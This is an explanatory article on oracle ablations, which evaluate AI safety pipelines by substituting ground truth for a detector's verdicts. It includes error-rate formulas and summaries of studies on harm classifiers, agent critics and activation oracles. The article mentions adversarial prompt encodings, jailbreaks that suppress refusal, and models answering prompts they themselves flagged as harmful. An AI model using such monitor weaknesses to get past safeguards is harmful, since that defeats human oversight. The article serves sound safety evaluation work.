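# Oracle ablations for evaluating safety pipelines: testing the intervention with a ground-truth detector

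## What an oracle ablation is

In an oracle ablation, an experimenter replaces the output of one learned part of a system with the correct answer and measures how much the final outcome changes. In AI safety, that part is usually a detector, which decides whether a case is bad. The detector may be a classifier, a probe that reads a model's internal states, or a second language model acting as critic, monitor or judge. The intervention is what happens after the detector flags a case, such as blocking a reply, rewriting it, making the model try again, handing the case to a person or, during training, lowering the reward. Replacing the detector's output with the truth shows whether the intervention would work if detection were perfect. The name is not standard, and researchers also use "oracle ceiling", "oracle upper bound", "ground truth monitor" and "oracle intervention probe".

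### A detector and a rewriter

Suppose a chat assistant's drafts pass through a safety filter before reaching the user. A detector flags drafts that look harmful, and a second language model rewrites the flagged drafts to remove the harm. The assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are harmful, and 46 harmful replies still reach users. The operator can't tell from these totals where the filter failed. The detector may have missed most of the 46, or it may have caught most of them and the rewriter left the harm in.

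Measuring each part separately distinguishes these cases. The table gives the four relevant rates for two hypothetical filters, A and B, that have the same end result.

| Rate | Meaning | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful drafts that the detector flags | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless drafts that the detector flags | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
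| Repair rate | share of flagged harmful drafts that the rewriter puts right | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Break rate | share of wrongly flagged harmless drafts that the rewriter spoils | 9 of 45 (20%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |

A spoiled draft might be a sound medical answer that no longer includes the dose the patient needed because the rewriter cut it. In filter A, 40 of the 46 leaks are drafts the detector missed. Filter B also has 46 leaks, but only 10 are drafts the detector missed, and the other 36 are failed rewrites.

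An oracle detector is a stand-in that returns the true label for every draft and is available only in the experiment. In both filters, it flags all 100 harmful drafts and none of the others, which eliminates the nine spoiled drafts. If the repair rates hold, A leaks 10 harmful replies and B leaks 40. These are the filters' ceilings, their best outcomes with an oracle in place. A better detector is therefore worth pursuing for A, but even a perfect one would stop only six more harmful replies in B. The repair rates may not hold, because drafts that a detector misses may also be harder to rewrite, and this is a reason to run the experiment rather than rely on the table.

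### Removing, replacing and forcing a component

Ordinary ablation, a standard method in machine learning, deletes a component and measures how much performance drops. Without the rewriter, all 100 harmful drafts go out. The detector and rewriter together reduce that number to 46 in both A and B. Deleting the detector is more awkward because the rewriter then has no signal to act on, so the experimenter must choose whether it rewrites every draft or none.

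Either choice is a forced verdict, a detector output that the experimenter fixes to be the same for every draft. With "always flag", the rewriter works on all 1,000 drafts, so its effect on harmful and harmless ones can be measured independently of the detector. "Never flag" gives the baseline. A forced verdict shows how the later part of the pipeline responds to a given signal, right or wrong. An oracle ablation shows what the pipeline would achieve if the signal were always right, and an ordinary ablation shows what it loses when the detector is removed.

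*MoDitector* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, uses both kinds of substitution. It describes a method for finding dangerous driving scenarios caused by a particular software module. To check the diagnosis, it reruns each scenario in a simulator with that module's output replaced. For perception, the replacement is the true positions of surrounding objects, and for prediction, it is the paths that other road users actually took. Planning and control have many acceptable outputs rather than a single true one, so for those modules the replacement makes the car brake immediately. The substitutions removed 89.2% of the perception failures, 89.3% of the prediction failures and all of the planning and control failures.

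The two lower figures are more informative. In roughly a tenth of those cases, the later modules drove the car into danger even though it had correct information about its surroundings. The two perfect scores come from forcing the output to be braking, although the paper classes braking as ground truth. They show that stopping would have prevented these failures, but not that a better planner could have driven on safely.

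### Two uses

An oracle ablation can show whether an intervention is worth building a detector for before anyone builds one. If the intervention does little good with true labels, a more accurate detector will rarely make it useful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent, a language model carrying out a task in many steps, would fail. The critic was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC measures how well the critic ranks failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet acting on its warnings cut one model's success rate by 26 percentage points, because the interruptions derailed runs that would have gone well. An oracle analysis found that perfect failure prediction would add at most 4 to 8 points, so a better critic would not have been worth building.

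The other use is to find the weaker part of an existing pipeline. Ng's draft textbook *Machine Learning Yearning* gives the example of a program that finds a cat in a picture and then decides whether the cat is Siamese. A team could spend years improving either part, so Ng advises attributing each mistake to one part or both before choosing which to work on.

Inspection can't always show which component caused a failure. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in a system for captioning images. One component listed the objects in a picture, another wrote candidate captions and a third picked the best. Only 57.8% of 1,000 test images got a satisfactory caption, and all three components could contribute to a single bad one. So the researchers paid crowd workers to correct the output of one component at a time, put the corrected output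 back into the system and had other workers grade the result. Correcting the final ranking improved the system by 27%, correcting the object detector by 18% and correcting the caption writer by 3%, although the system's designers had expected the object detector to matter most.

In the same experiment, improving one component sometimes made the whole system worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the object detector had wrongly listed a computer. When the list was corrected, the captioning component, which assigned a low probability to bears wearing glasses, produced a caption about a person. The later components had adapted to the earlier one's mistakes. An oracle ablation can therefore score lower than the original system, and the lower score then reflects how the other components behave.

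A recent case from chemistry shows the opposite pattern to the failing agents. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares a language model's claims with reference databases. When a claim fails the check, the checker gives the model the correct value and has it answer again. They estimated all four rates in the table above directly from their runs. The repair rate was between 80% and 97% for every type of claim, while recall ranged from 19% to 94%, so further work on the repair step could add little.

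In both uses, the ideal part will not be available once the system is in service, so a pipeline that works with an oracle may not work with any detector people can build.

### Other meanings of "oracle"

In practice, the oracle in an oracle ablation is a set of labels that the experimenter treats as the truth, and those labels can be wrong. When Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, an electronic property of materials, against a single database, the checker reported 116 errors. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that didn't match the database because it held calculated values, and the method of calculation underestimates the gap.

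An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary words, about another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested such models on others that had learned to keep a secret. The activation oracle recovered a hidden instruction in 59% of cases and a secret word in 21%, against 52% and 4% for the best earlier interpretability methods. This is good progress, but it is still far from ground truth. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also reports activation oracles that fail to name particular concepts after further fine-tuning, although the information is still present inside them. In a safety pipeline, an activation oracle would be a detector that an oracle ablation could replace with ground truth, not the source of the ground truth.

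In a third sense, used in software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, from a list of expected results to a person reading the screen. In benchmarks for AI agents, the scoring function does this job, typically by running a reference solution and comparing the end states. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that such benchmarks test everything except their own oracle, and proposes planting defects in the scoring code to see whether they are detected. Language models now write test oracles too, with mixed results. Of the 83 studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), 44 report that the model asserted behaviour the program does not have, 38 report checks too loose to catch faults, and 11 report checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour.

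The software meaning of "oracle" overlaps with the one used here whenever an experimenter takes the true labels for an agent's runs from a benchmark's scoring function. If the scoring function is too lenient, it will mark some failed runs as successes, and the "perfect" detector will not flag them.

### Models that answer questions they have flagged

A correct verdict does not reliably lead to a correct action, so measuring the detector is not enough. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found a wide gap between verdicts and actions. They had set out to compare commercial filters for harmful requests with general-purpose language models doing the same job. Their benchmark has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 adversarial variants, in which a request is encoded (in Base64,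 for example), placed inside a story, or reworded by an attacking model until it gets through.

Mariaccia and colleagues turned language models into detectors by instructing them to output only 1 for a harmful prompt or 0 for a benign one. This crude method worked well. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of the plain harmful prompts and 1.5% of the benign ones, though it may have had a slight advantage because it had also produced the first round of labels. The researchers then compared each model's classifications with its behaviour when it received the same prompts as ordinary questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's did on more than 50%. The researchers call this a lack of "metacognitive coherence".

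The paper's abstract describes these figures as the share of questions that models answer after correctly identifying them as harmful. But the underlying chart also counts prompts that a model judged benign and then refused, and the test included borderline prompts, where answering a flagged question may do no damage. So the share of plainly harmful questions that models flagged and then answered could be much smaller than 30% or 50%, and the published totals do not separate it out.

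Later work separates these cases. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses one judge to decide whether a reply shows awareness of the harm and another to decide whether it withholds the help. It calls recognising the harm but helping anyway "informed compliance", and refusing with no sign of understanding why "blind refusal". A raw count of informed compliance can still mislead. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a monitor that reads internal states on three models, and found 45, 218 and 143 harmful prompts that the monitor flagged and the model had apparently answered. Of twelve replies whose openings were read, two were refusals whose wording the automatic check did not recognise, about half hedged or answered a sanitised version of the request, and three or four complied outright.

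The 2025 results are also old: the models date from early that year or before, and the ranking of detectors has since changed. The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compared 33 systems and found that the best specialised filters now equal the best general models at recognising harmful content, with both at 93% to 96%. But a better detector does not by itself close the gap between verdict and reply, because the gap has other causes.

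One is that nothing in the 2025 test connected the model's verdict to its reply. The model gave them in separate exchanges, and a user who simply asks the question does not tell the model to classify it first. The two are also only loosely connected inside the model. *HARC* (2026) found two directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that tracks refusal. These directions are quite different in some layers, and in the Llama model they diverge most in the late layers, near the output. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had already argued for the same separation. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeed by suppressing the refusal signal regardless of whether the harm signal is present.

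Mariaccia and colleagues suggest simple scaffolding as a remedy, which gets the verdict first and then acts on it. If ordinary software outside the model blocks every flagged question, the repair rate is 100% by construction, and so is the break rate, because every benign question flagged by mistake goes unanswered. Only the detector's accuracy then matters. At the rates measured for Mistral Large, such a block would refuse 10.6% of benign questions and still pass about one in seven of the plainly worded harmful ones to the model. A gentler intervention would put the verdict into the model's prompt as a warning and let the model reply. Its repair rate could be anywhere between zero and 100%, and an easy way to measure it is to force the verdict "harmful" on questions already known to be harmful and count how many the model still answers.

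## The arithmetic of detecting and then intervening

Five numbers determine how much a detector and an intervention together lower the final error rate: the share of cases that are bad initially, the detector's recall and false-positive rate, and the intervention's repair rate and break rate. Polat and colleagues derived a formula for this to analyse their chemistry checker, and Vasudev and colleagues derived one for critics that interrupt agents. The two formulas are equivalent once their terms are matched up, and setting the detector's errors to zero gives the ceiling on the improvement. This calculation rests on assumptions that can fail, so an experiment with an oracle detector may give a different answer.

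### The error rate after intervention

Call the initial error rate e₀, the recall r_d, the repair rate r_p, the false-positive rate φ and the break rate ρ. A bad case becomes good only if the detector flags it and the intervention then puts it right, which happens with probability r_d·r_p. Bad cases therefore contribute e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) to the final error rate. A good case becomes bad only if the detector flags it by mistake and the intervention spoils it, which happens with probability φ·ρ, so good cases contribute (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ. The final error rate, e₁, is the sum:

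e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) + (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ

The reduction in error is the difference between e₀ and e₁:

e₀ − e₁ = e₀·r_d·r_p − (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ

For filter A in the earlier example, the bad cases contribute 0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.046, which is the 46 leaks per 1,000 drafts. The good cases contribute 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009, which is the nine spoiled replies per 1,000 drafts.

The formula is exact as long as the intervention leaves unflagged cases alone, the repair and break rates come from cases the detector actually flagged, and every case ends as either good or bad. The last condition often fails with language models, because a model may decline to answer when told to correct itself. Polat and colleagues handled this by counting only claims the model committed to both with and without the checker. In a safety filter, replacing a harmful reply with a refusal is plainly a repair, but replacing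 a harmless reply with a refusal could count as a broken case or as a minor inconvenience, and the break rate depends on which the analyst chooses.

For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured an initial error rate of 22%, a recall of 0.82 and a repair rate of 0.97. If we ignore false alarms, the formula gives a final error rate of 4.5%, and they observed about 4%. This agreement is a check that their figures are consistent, not evidence for a theory, because the rates come from the same runs as the result and the formula must hold for any runs that meet its conditions.

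When a model makes almost no errors, e₀ is close to zero and only the loss term, (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ, remains. Adding a detector and intervention to such a model can do harm but almost no good. Polat and colleagues also express the loss in terms of precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually bad. The loss equals the share of all cases that the detector flags, times one minus the precision, times the break rate. A detector that achieves excellent recall by flagging nearly everything can therefore still do damage.

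The repair rate depends on both the intervention and the information that comes with the flag. The chemistry checker also supplies the correct value, but a detector that only raises an alarm leaves the model to guess again. For a fact the model never learned, the repair rate is then close to zero. An oracle that supplies true labels therefore has a different ceiling from one that supplies true answers, and only the oracle with true labels can stand in for an ordinary detector.

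### When intervening does more good than harm

Vasudev and colleagues start from pairs of runs. An agent attempts the same N tasks twice, once alone and once with the critic switched on. Suppose it fails F tasks and succeeds at S tasks when working alone. With the critic on, it succeeds at C of the F failed tasks, which are recoveries, and fails B of the S successful ones, which are disruptions. The baseline failure rate is p = F/N, the recovery rate is r = C/F and the disruption rate is d = B/S. The success rate changes by (C − B)/N, which in terms of these rates is:

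change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives the condition for intervening:

p > d/(r + d)

If an intervention recovers 20% of failing runs and disrupts 10% of successful ones, it helps only an agent that fails more than a third of the time. If the two rates are swapped, that threshold rises to two-thirds. In one pilot, the measured rates put it at about 82%.

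This is the error formula written with different variables. The baseline failure rate p is the initial error rate e₀. A recovery requires a correct flag and a successful repair, so r = r_d·r_p, and a disruption requires a false flag and a broken run, so d = φ·ρ. With these substitutions, the change in success equals the reduction in error.

The two versions require different records. An operator can estimate p, r and d by switching the critic on and off, without logging any flags, and these estimates are enough to decide whether to deploy the critic. To decide which part to improve, the operator needs to split r and d into the four underlying rates.

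Chance complicates the paired version. Agents usually choose their actions partly at random, so the same task can fail on one run and succeed on the next without any intervention. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of success on every run of a task, and is paired with a critic that never intervenes, about 60% of the tasks that failed on the first run will succeed on the second, and about 40% of those that succeeded will fail. So r is 0.6 and d is 0.4, and the net change is correctly zero (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0). But an analyst who set d to zero to represent a perfect critic would calculate a gain of 24 percentage points, which comes entirely from keeping the better of two attempts. The analyst can avoid this mistake by running the agent alone twice and subtracting the recoveries that happen anyway.

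### The ceiling, with an example

With a perfect detector, r_d is 1 and φ is 0, so the formula reduces to:

ceiling: e₁ = e₀(1 − r_p)

With a ground-truth detector, the only errors left are failed repairs. A real pipeline falls short of this by e₀·r_p·(1 − r_d), the repairable cases that the detector missed, plus (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ, the good cases that false alarms spoiled. In Vasudev and colleagues' notation, setting d to zero removes only the second loss. The measured r still includes the critic's misses, so p·r is below the ceiling whenever recall is below 1.

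Suppose a chat assistant receives 10,000 requests, and 1% of them would lead to a harmful reply. Of the replies it is applied to, the intervention repairs 80% of the harmful ones and spoils 10% of the harmless ones. A real detector has a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it flags 70 of the 100 harmful replies and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The intervention repairs 56 of the 70, leaving 44 harmful replies in total, and spoils about 20 of the 198. The table compares this pipeline with versions that change one or more of these rates.

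| Pipeline | Harmful replies left | Harmless replies spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector or intervention | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Real detector | 44 | 20 | 64 |
| Real detector, every repair succeeds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Real detector without false positives | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Real detector with perfect recall | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Oracle detector | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| "Always flag" | 20 | 990 | 1,010 |

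Raising recall to 1 would remove 24 errors, while a perfect rewriter would remove only 14, so the detector is the part to improve here. The oracle detector and the "always flag" verdict both leave 20 harmful replies, but always flagging also spoils 990 harmless replies, while the oracle spoils none. An evaluation that counts only harmful replies therefore can't distinguish perfect detection from flagging every reply.

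If a harmful reply and a spoiled one are equally bad, the pipeline breaks even when it spoils as many replies as it repairs. It repairs 56, and the intervention spoils 10% of the harmless replies it receives, so the break-even false-positive rate is 56 / (9,900 × 0.1), or about 5.7%. At that rate, the detector would flag about 560 harmless replies along with the 70 harmful ones. In safety work, it is rarely realistic to treat the two as equally bad. If one harmful reply is as bad as ten spoiled ones, the break-even rate rises to about 57%, and the pipeline would still do more good than harm with a detector that flags half of all harmless replies.

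### Why separately measured rates may not multiply

To use the formula, one can measure recall on a labelled test set, measure the repair rate by forcing the verdict "flag" on known bad cases, and multiply the two. The result is correct only if the cases the detector catches are, on average, as easy to repair as the ones it misses.

For each bad case, let D be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Let R be 1 if the intervention would put the case right once flagged, and 0 otherwise. The pipeline repairs a case only when both are 1, so the share repaired is the average of D·R. By the definition of covariance, this is:

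share repaired = r_d·r_p + Cov(D, R)

Here r_p is the repair rate over all bad cases, including those the detector would miss. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be easy for both the detector and the intervention, and negative when cases that are easy for one tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose half of the harmful drafts are plainly worded and half are disguised, and the detector flags 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the disguised ones. Its recall is 0.6. If the rewriter also succeeds on 90% of the plain drafts and 30% of the disguised ones, its overall repair rate is 0.6. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.36, but the pipeline repairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 of the harmful drafts, assuming that detection and repair are independent within each group.

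The rewriter might instead succeed on 30% of the plain drafts and 90% of the disguised ones. This could happen if plainly harmful drafts are harmful throughout, while disguised ones contain a single bad sentence that is easy to cut. The two separately measured rates are still 0.6, and their product is still 0.36, but the pipeline now repairs only (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.27 of the drafts. The covariance between the two rates is 0.09 in the matching case and −0.09 in this one.

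Measuring the repair rate inside the running pipeline avoids this error but gives the wrong ceiling, because the measurement only covers flagged drafts. In the matching case, the pipeline flags 0.6 of all harmful drafts and repairs 0.45 of the total, so its repair rate appears to be 75%. In the opposed case, it appears to be 45%. With perfect detection, the rewriter would receive every harmful draft and repair 60% of them in both cases. A ceiling calculated from the pipeline's logs would be too high in the matching case and too low in the opposed one. To calculate it correctly, the analyst also needs to measure how the intervention performs on cases the detector misses, using an oracle detector or a forced verdict.

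The covariance is small when either rate hardly varies from case to case. The chemistry checker's repair rate was high for every type of claim, so differences between the types would matter little. But that rate comes only from claims the checker flagged, so it does not show how well the model would have corrected the claims the checker missed. Recall can also change between a test set and a running system. Polat and colleagues found lower recall in the running system than on stored answers, partly because the model has to state the faulty claim again before the checker can catch it.

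### When a label oracle is not an upper bound

The oracle detector described so far is a label oracle, which flags exactly the cases that are bad or will fail. A benefit oracle flags exactly the cases in which intervening improves the outcome. The two perform equally well when every outcome is either good or bad and intervening has no drawback apart from its effect on the outcome. Intervening then can't make a bad case worse or a good case better, so no detector can beat the label oracle.

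The equality fails when interventions have costs. Handing a hopeless task to an expensive model wastes money, and so does warning an agent that will ignore the warning. The equality also fails when outcomes vary by degree, because an intervention may make a poor result worse or improve an acceptable result that a label oracle would never flag.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, give this difference a precise form. They consider an agent partway through a task, in a state h that consists of everything in the run so far. A controller can let the agent continue, intervene (for example, by handing the task to a stronger model) or quit. For each action a, Q_a(h) is the expected value of the final outcome, with costs included. The failure risk is the probability that continuing ends with a value of zero or less. The advantage of intervening is a different quantity:

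τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

Failure risk concerns only what happens if the agent continues, while the advantage compares that with what happens if it doesn't. In the paper's example, two runs have the same risk score, 0.82. A handoff would rescue one, but the other can't be rescued, so the controller should quit. A rule that uses only the score must treat both runs alike. Recalibrating the score to match the true failure rate doesn't help, because any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the runs in the same order.

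Most detectors reduce the run to some summary g(h), such as a risk score or a yes/no flag. Zhang and colleagues define a summary as sufficient for control if some rule that sees only the summary picks a best action with probability 1. When the choice is just between continuing and intervening, this requires the summary to reveal whether the advantage is positive or negative, apart from ties. If the summary isn't sufficient, the loss is:

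Gap(g) = E[max_a Q_a(h)] − E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]

The first term is the average value achieved by a controller that observes the whole state and picks the best action. The second is the value achieved by the best controller that observes only the summary g and must choose the same action for all states that share it. The gap is never negative, and is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient.

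The gap between a label oracle and a benefit oracle can be large, even though the label oracle predicts failure perfectly. Suppose that a set of runs will all fail if the agent continues, and that a handoff would rescue exactly half of them. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues scores a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, and subtracts 0.05 for a handoff. (It also subtracts a little for each step, which this example leaves out.) A label oracle flags every run. Handing them all off scores 0.95 half of the time and −1.05 the other half, an average of −0.05, so a controller with only this flag does better to quit every time and score 0. A benefit oracle hands off the runs that can be rescued and quits the rest, which makes its average, and therefore the gap, 0.475.

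Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. Suppose that, among states with the same summary, one action is best by at least γ in some states and a different action is best by at least γ in others. The loss is then at least γ times the smaller of the two groups' shares, averaged over all values of the summary. In the example, the margin is at least 0.95 in both halves, so the bound is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which equals the full loss.

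Zhang and colleagues note that if an intervention always succeeds, the probability of failure is enough to decide when to use it, since one only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify intervening. A benefit oracle is worth building when the intervention only sometimes works. In one simulated household benchmark, training a controller to predict the value of intervening, rather than the probability of failure, removed most of its avoidable loss.

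A benefit oracle built from single runs can also overstate the best success rate a controller could achieve. Suppose continuing and intervening each succeed half the time, independently and unpredictably. Trying both and keeping the better result succeeds 75% of the time, but no controller choosing in advance could exceed 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this inflation in their own measurements, so they rely on differences between controllers tested on the same runs, where the inflation cancels out.

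### When true inputs make a model worse

The formula for the ceiling assumes that replacing the detector's output with the truth leaves the repair and break rates unchanged. This can fail if a later part of the system has adapted to the detector's errors, as in the captioning system. True inputs can then make the result worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the damage can be severe.

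A concept-based model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then uses them to predict the answer, such as the species. Because the list of concepts is usually incomplete, many of these models also use a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers that carry other information useful for predicting the answer. A person can correct a wrong concept, which should improve the answer, but the correction doesn't change the residual.

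Earlier work had proposed two conditions under which such corrections would be safe. X is the input, Y is the answer, C is a true concept, Ĉ is the model's prediction of C, and Z is the residual. I(Y; Z | C) measures how much information Z adds about Y once C is known.

- **Sufficiency** requires I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so that the residual contains everything useful in the input that the true concept leaves out. This is unrelated to sufficiency for control.
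- **Localisation** requires, for a single concept, I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; Ĉ | Z), so that the predicted concept contributes as much beyond the residual as the true concept does on its own.

The theorem shows that these conditions don't guarantee safety. For every error probability p between 0 and ½ and every positive number n, there is a dataset and a model that predicts the concept wrongly with probability p and gives a wrong answer with probability p. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p does. Yet replacing the predicted concept with the true one, while leaving the residual fixed, raises the average squared error by at least n·p. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the intervention can increase the error by any amount even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

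The proof constructs a model whose residual can be interpreted only together with the predicted concept. The answer is C + b·U, where C and a hidden factor U are each 0 or 1 at random and b is the square root of n + 1. The residual records whether U equals the *predicted* concept. The second stage computes U from the residual and whatever concept value it receives.

With b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, the right answer is 1. The first stage wrongly predicts a concept of 0, and because U is also 0, the residual is "same". The second stage then correctly computes U as 0 and answers 0, which is off by 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1, the residual is still "same", so the second stage computes U as 1 and answers 11, which is off by 10. If the first stage errs 10% of the time, correcting every concept raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 10.

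This existence result doesn't mean that most models behave this way. In the construction, the share of wrong answers is p both before and after the correction, and only the size of the errors grows. It can grow without limit because larger values of b stretch the range of possible answers. A count of good and bad cases, as in the error formula, would show no change.

Verghese and colleagues found that harm of this kind was common but small in trained models. They used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species and trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Some of the models had received extra training to do well once every concept was correct. In these models, full correction slightly reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections.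 At the worst point, the loss had risen by only 0.0054 on average. Adding a training penalty for every harmful step reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise to 0.0004.

The partly corrected states resemble a safety pipeline in which the experimenter replaces only one of several detectors with ground truth. If a later component has learned to combine all of the detectors' scores, one perfect score among imperfect ones is a kind of input that was absent from its training data. A fixed rule that blocks every flagged reply avoids this problem because it isn't trained on the detector's mistakes. Retraining a learned component on ground-truth inputs and repeating the test would show whether a poor result with the oracle comes from this mismatch or from a useless intervention.

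### Which part to test first

A team that has neither part yet must decide where to start. Suppose the pipeline is useful only if both the detector and the intervention pass their tests, and the team stops as soon as one fails. Let c_I and c_D be the costs of testing the intervention and the detector, and let q_I and q_D be their chances of passing. If the team tests the intervention first, it pays for the detector test only when the intervention passes, so the expected cost is c_I + q_I·c_D. The opposite order costs c_D + q_D·c_I. Comparing the two shows that the intervention should go first when:

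c_I/(1 − q_I) < c_D/(1 − q_D)

The best test to run first is quick and likely to fail. Testing a rewriter on drafts that people have already labelled might take one week, with a 0.5 chance that the rewriter passes. Building and testing a detector might take eight weeks, with a 0.6 chance that it passes. If the second test is run only when the first passes, testing the rewriter first takes 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 weeks on average, and testing the detector first takes 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6 weeks.

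*Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) treats sorting tests by this ratio as a well-known method. The method requires the tests to be independent when there are three or more parts. With only two, the expected cost depends only on the first test's chance of passing, so independence isn't needed. The essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* similarly advises researchers to start with the tasks that yield the most information per unit of time, which are not always the hardest.

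The rule minimises work rather than time. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) studies the case where there is a deadline and several tests can run at once. In the example, a team could start both tests together and drop the detector test if the rewriter fails after a week. This raises the expected work only from 5 weeks to 5.5, and if both parts pass, the team finishes in eight weeks instead of nine.

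A different rule applies when a running pipeline starts to fail. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on test ordering, covers the case where exactly one part is at fault. The best order then sorts the parts by the cost of testing each one divided by the probability that it is at fault, and the last part needs no test because the others have been ruled out. With only a detector and an intervention, testing either one identifies the faulty part, so the cheaper test is enough. But in a safety pipeline both parts often contribute to the failure, as they did in filters A and B, so the team has to measure both.

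There are sometimes good reasons to test the detector first. A detector can be useful even if no intervention works, because an operator can use it to count incidents, choose cases for people to review or notice a new kind of attack. If the team would build the detector anyway, the time that takes shouldn't count in the comparison. Some detectors also take very little time to test. In the study by Mariaccia and colleagues, a one-line instruction turned language models into harm classifiers, and trying it would take perhaps a day. If the detector test takes 0.2 weeks and the other numbers stay the same, starting with the detector takes 0.8 weeks on average, compared with 1.1 weeks for starting with the rewriter.

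The two parts may also need to be designed together, because how well each must perform depends on the other. In the example with 10,000 requests, a detector with a recall of 0.7 could have a false-positive rate of up to 5.7% when paired with the rewriter. If the intervention instead blocked every flagged reply, its repair and break rates would both be 100%. The limit would then fall to 70 / 9,900, or about 0.7%, and the detector with a 2% false-positive rate would go from acceptable to harmful. A quick trial of the intervention is useful even if the team plans to develop both parts together, because the intervention's repair and break rates determine how accurate the detector has to be.

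## How an oracle experiment is set up

An oracle experiment runs the same cases through several versions of a pipeline, called arms, that differ mainly in where the flags come from. The experimenter can't tell from the oracle arm's score alone whether an improvement came from correct flags, frequent intervention or luck, so the experiment needs other arms for comparison.

### The arms

In the simplest arm, the model or agent runs without intervention. A plain rerun repeats this with fresh random choices. The never-flag arm keeps the whole pipeline in place but fixes every verdict at "good". It can score differently from the no-intervention arm because a pipeline may affect a run without flagging anything, for example by adding instructions to the prompt or using up part of a time limit.

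In each remaining arm, the intervention can act on flags from the learned detector, the oracle detector, a rule that flags everything, or a random draw that flags as many cases as the learned detector does. A degraded oracle is an oracle detector with errors added at a known rate, and those errors should resemble a real detector's.

| Arms compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Plain rerun and no intervention | chance variation between runs |
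| Never flag and no intervention | side effects of having the pipeline in place |
| Learned detector and never flag | benefit of the pipeline as it stands |
| Learned detector and random flags | benefit of choosing the right cases, for the same number of interventions |
| Oracle detector and never flag | benefit of the intervention when every flag is right |
| Oracle detector and learned detector | cost of the detector's mistakes |
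| Always flag and oracle detector | cost of intervening on good cases |
| Degraded oracle and oracle detector | how fast the benefit shrinks as errors increase |

A team can run the never-flag, always-flag and oracle arms before it has a detector, and should do so when the cost rule above favours testing the intervention first.

The always-flag arm is easy to overlook. In an online test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent working alone completed 24% of household tasks. Handing tasks to a stronger model whenever a failure score was high raised this to 37%, but handing over every task raised it to 40%, so the first gain alone doesn't show that the score helped. The score-based rule did better under the scoring scheme described earlier, so whether always flagging is better can depend on which outcome the experimenter counts.

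### Random flags at a matched rate

A detector that flags runs at random can beat the no-intervention arm, so beating that arm doesn't prove that a detector works. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its tasks, and an intervention rescues 40% of failing runs and breaks 10% of successful ones. Flagging a random half of the runs then raises the success rate by 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1), or 10 percentage points.

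Random flags at the learned detector's rate remove this illusion. If the learned detector flags a share f of all cases, random flags at that rate have a recall of f and a false-positive rate of f. Putting both detectors into the error formula and subtracting gives the learned detector's advantage, provided that the repair and break rates don't depend on which cases get the flags:

advantage over random flags = e₀(1 − e₀)(r_d − φ)(r_p + ρ)

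The advantage is zero when the detector flags good and bad cases equally often, however effective the intervention is. For the chat assistant with 10,000 requests, the real detector left 64 errors. Flagging the same number of replies at random would leave 124, more than the 100 errors with no pipeline, because nearly all the flags would fall on harmless replies.

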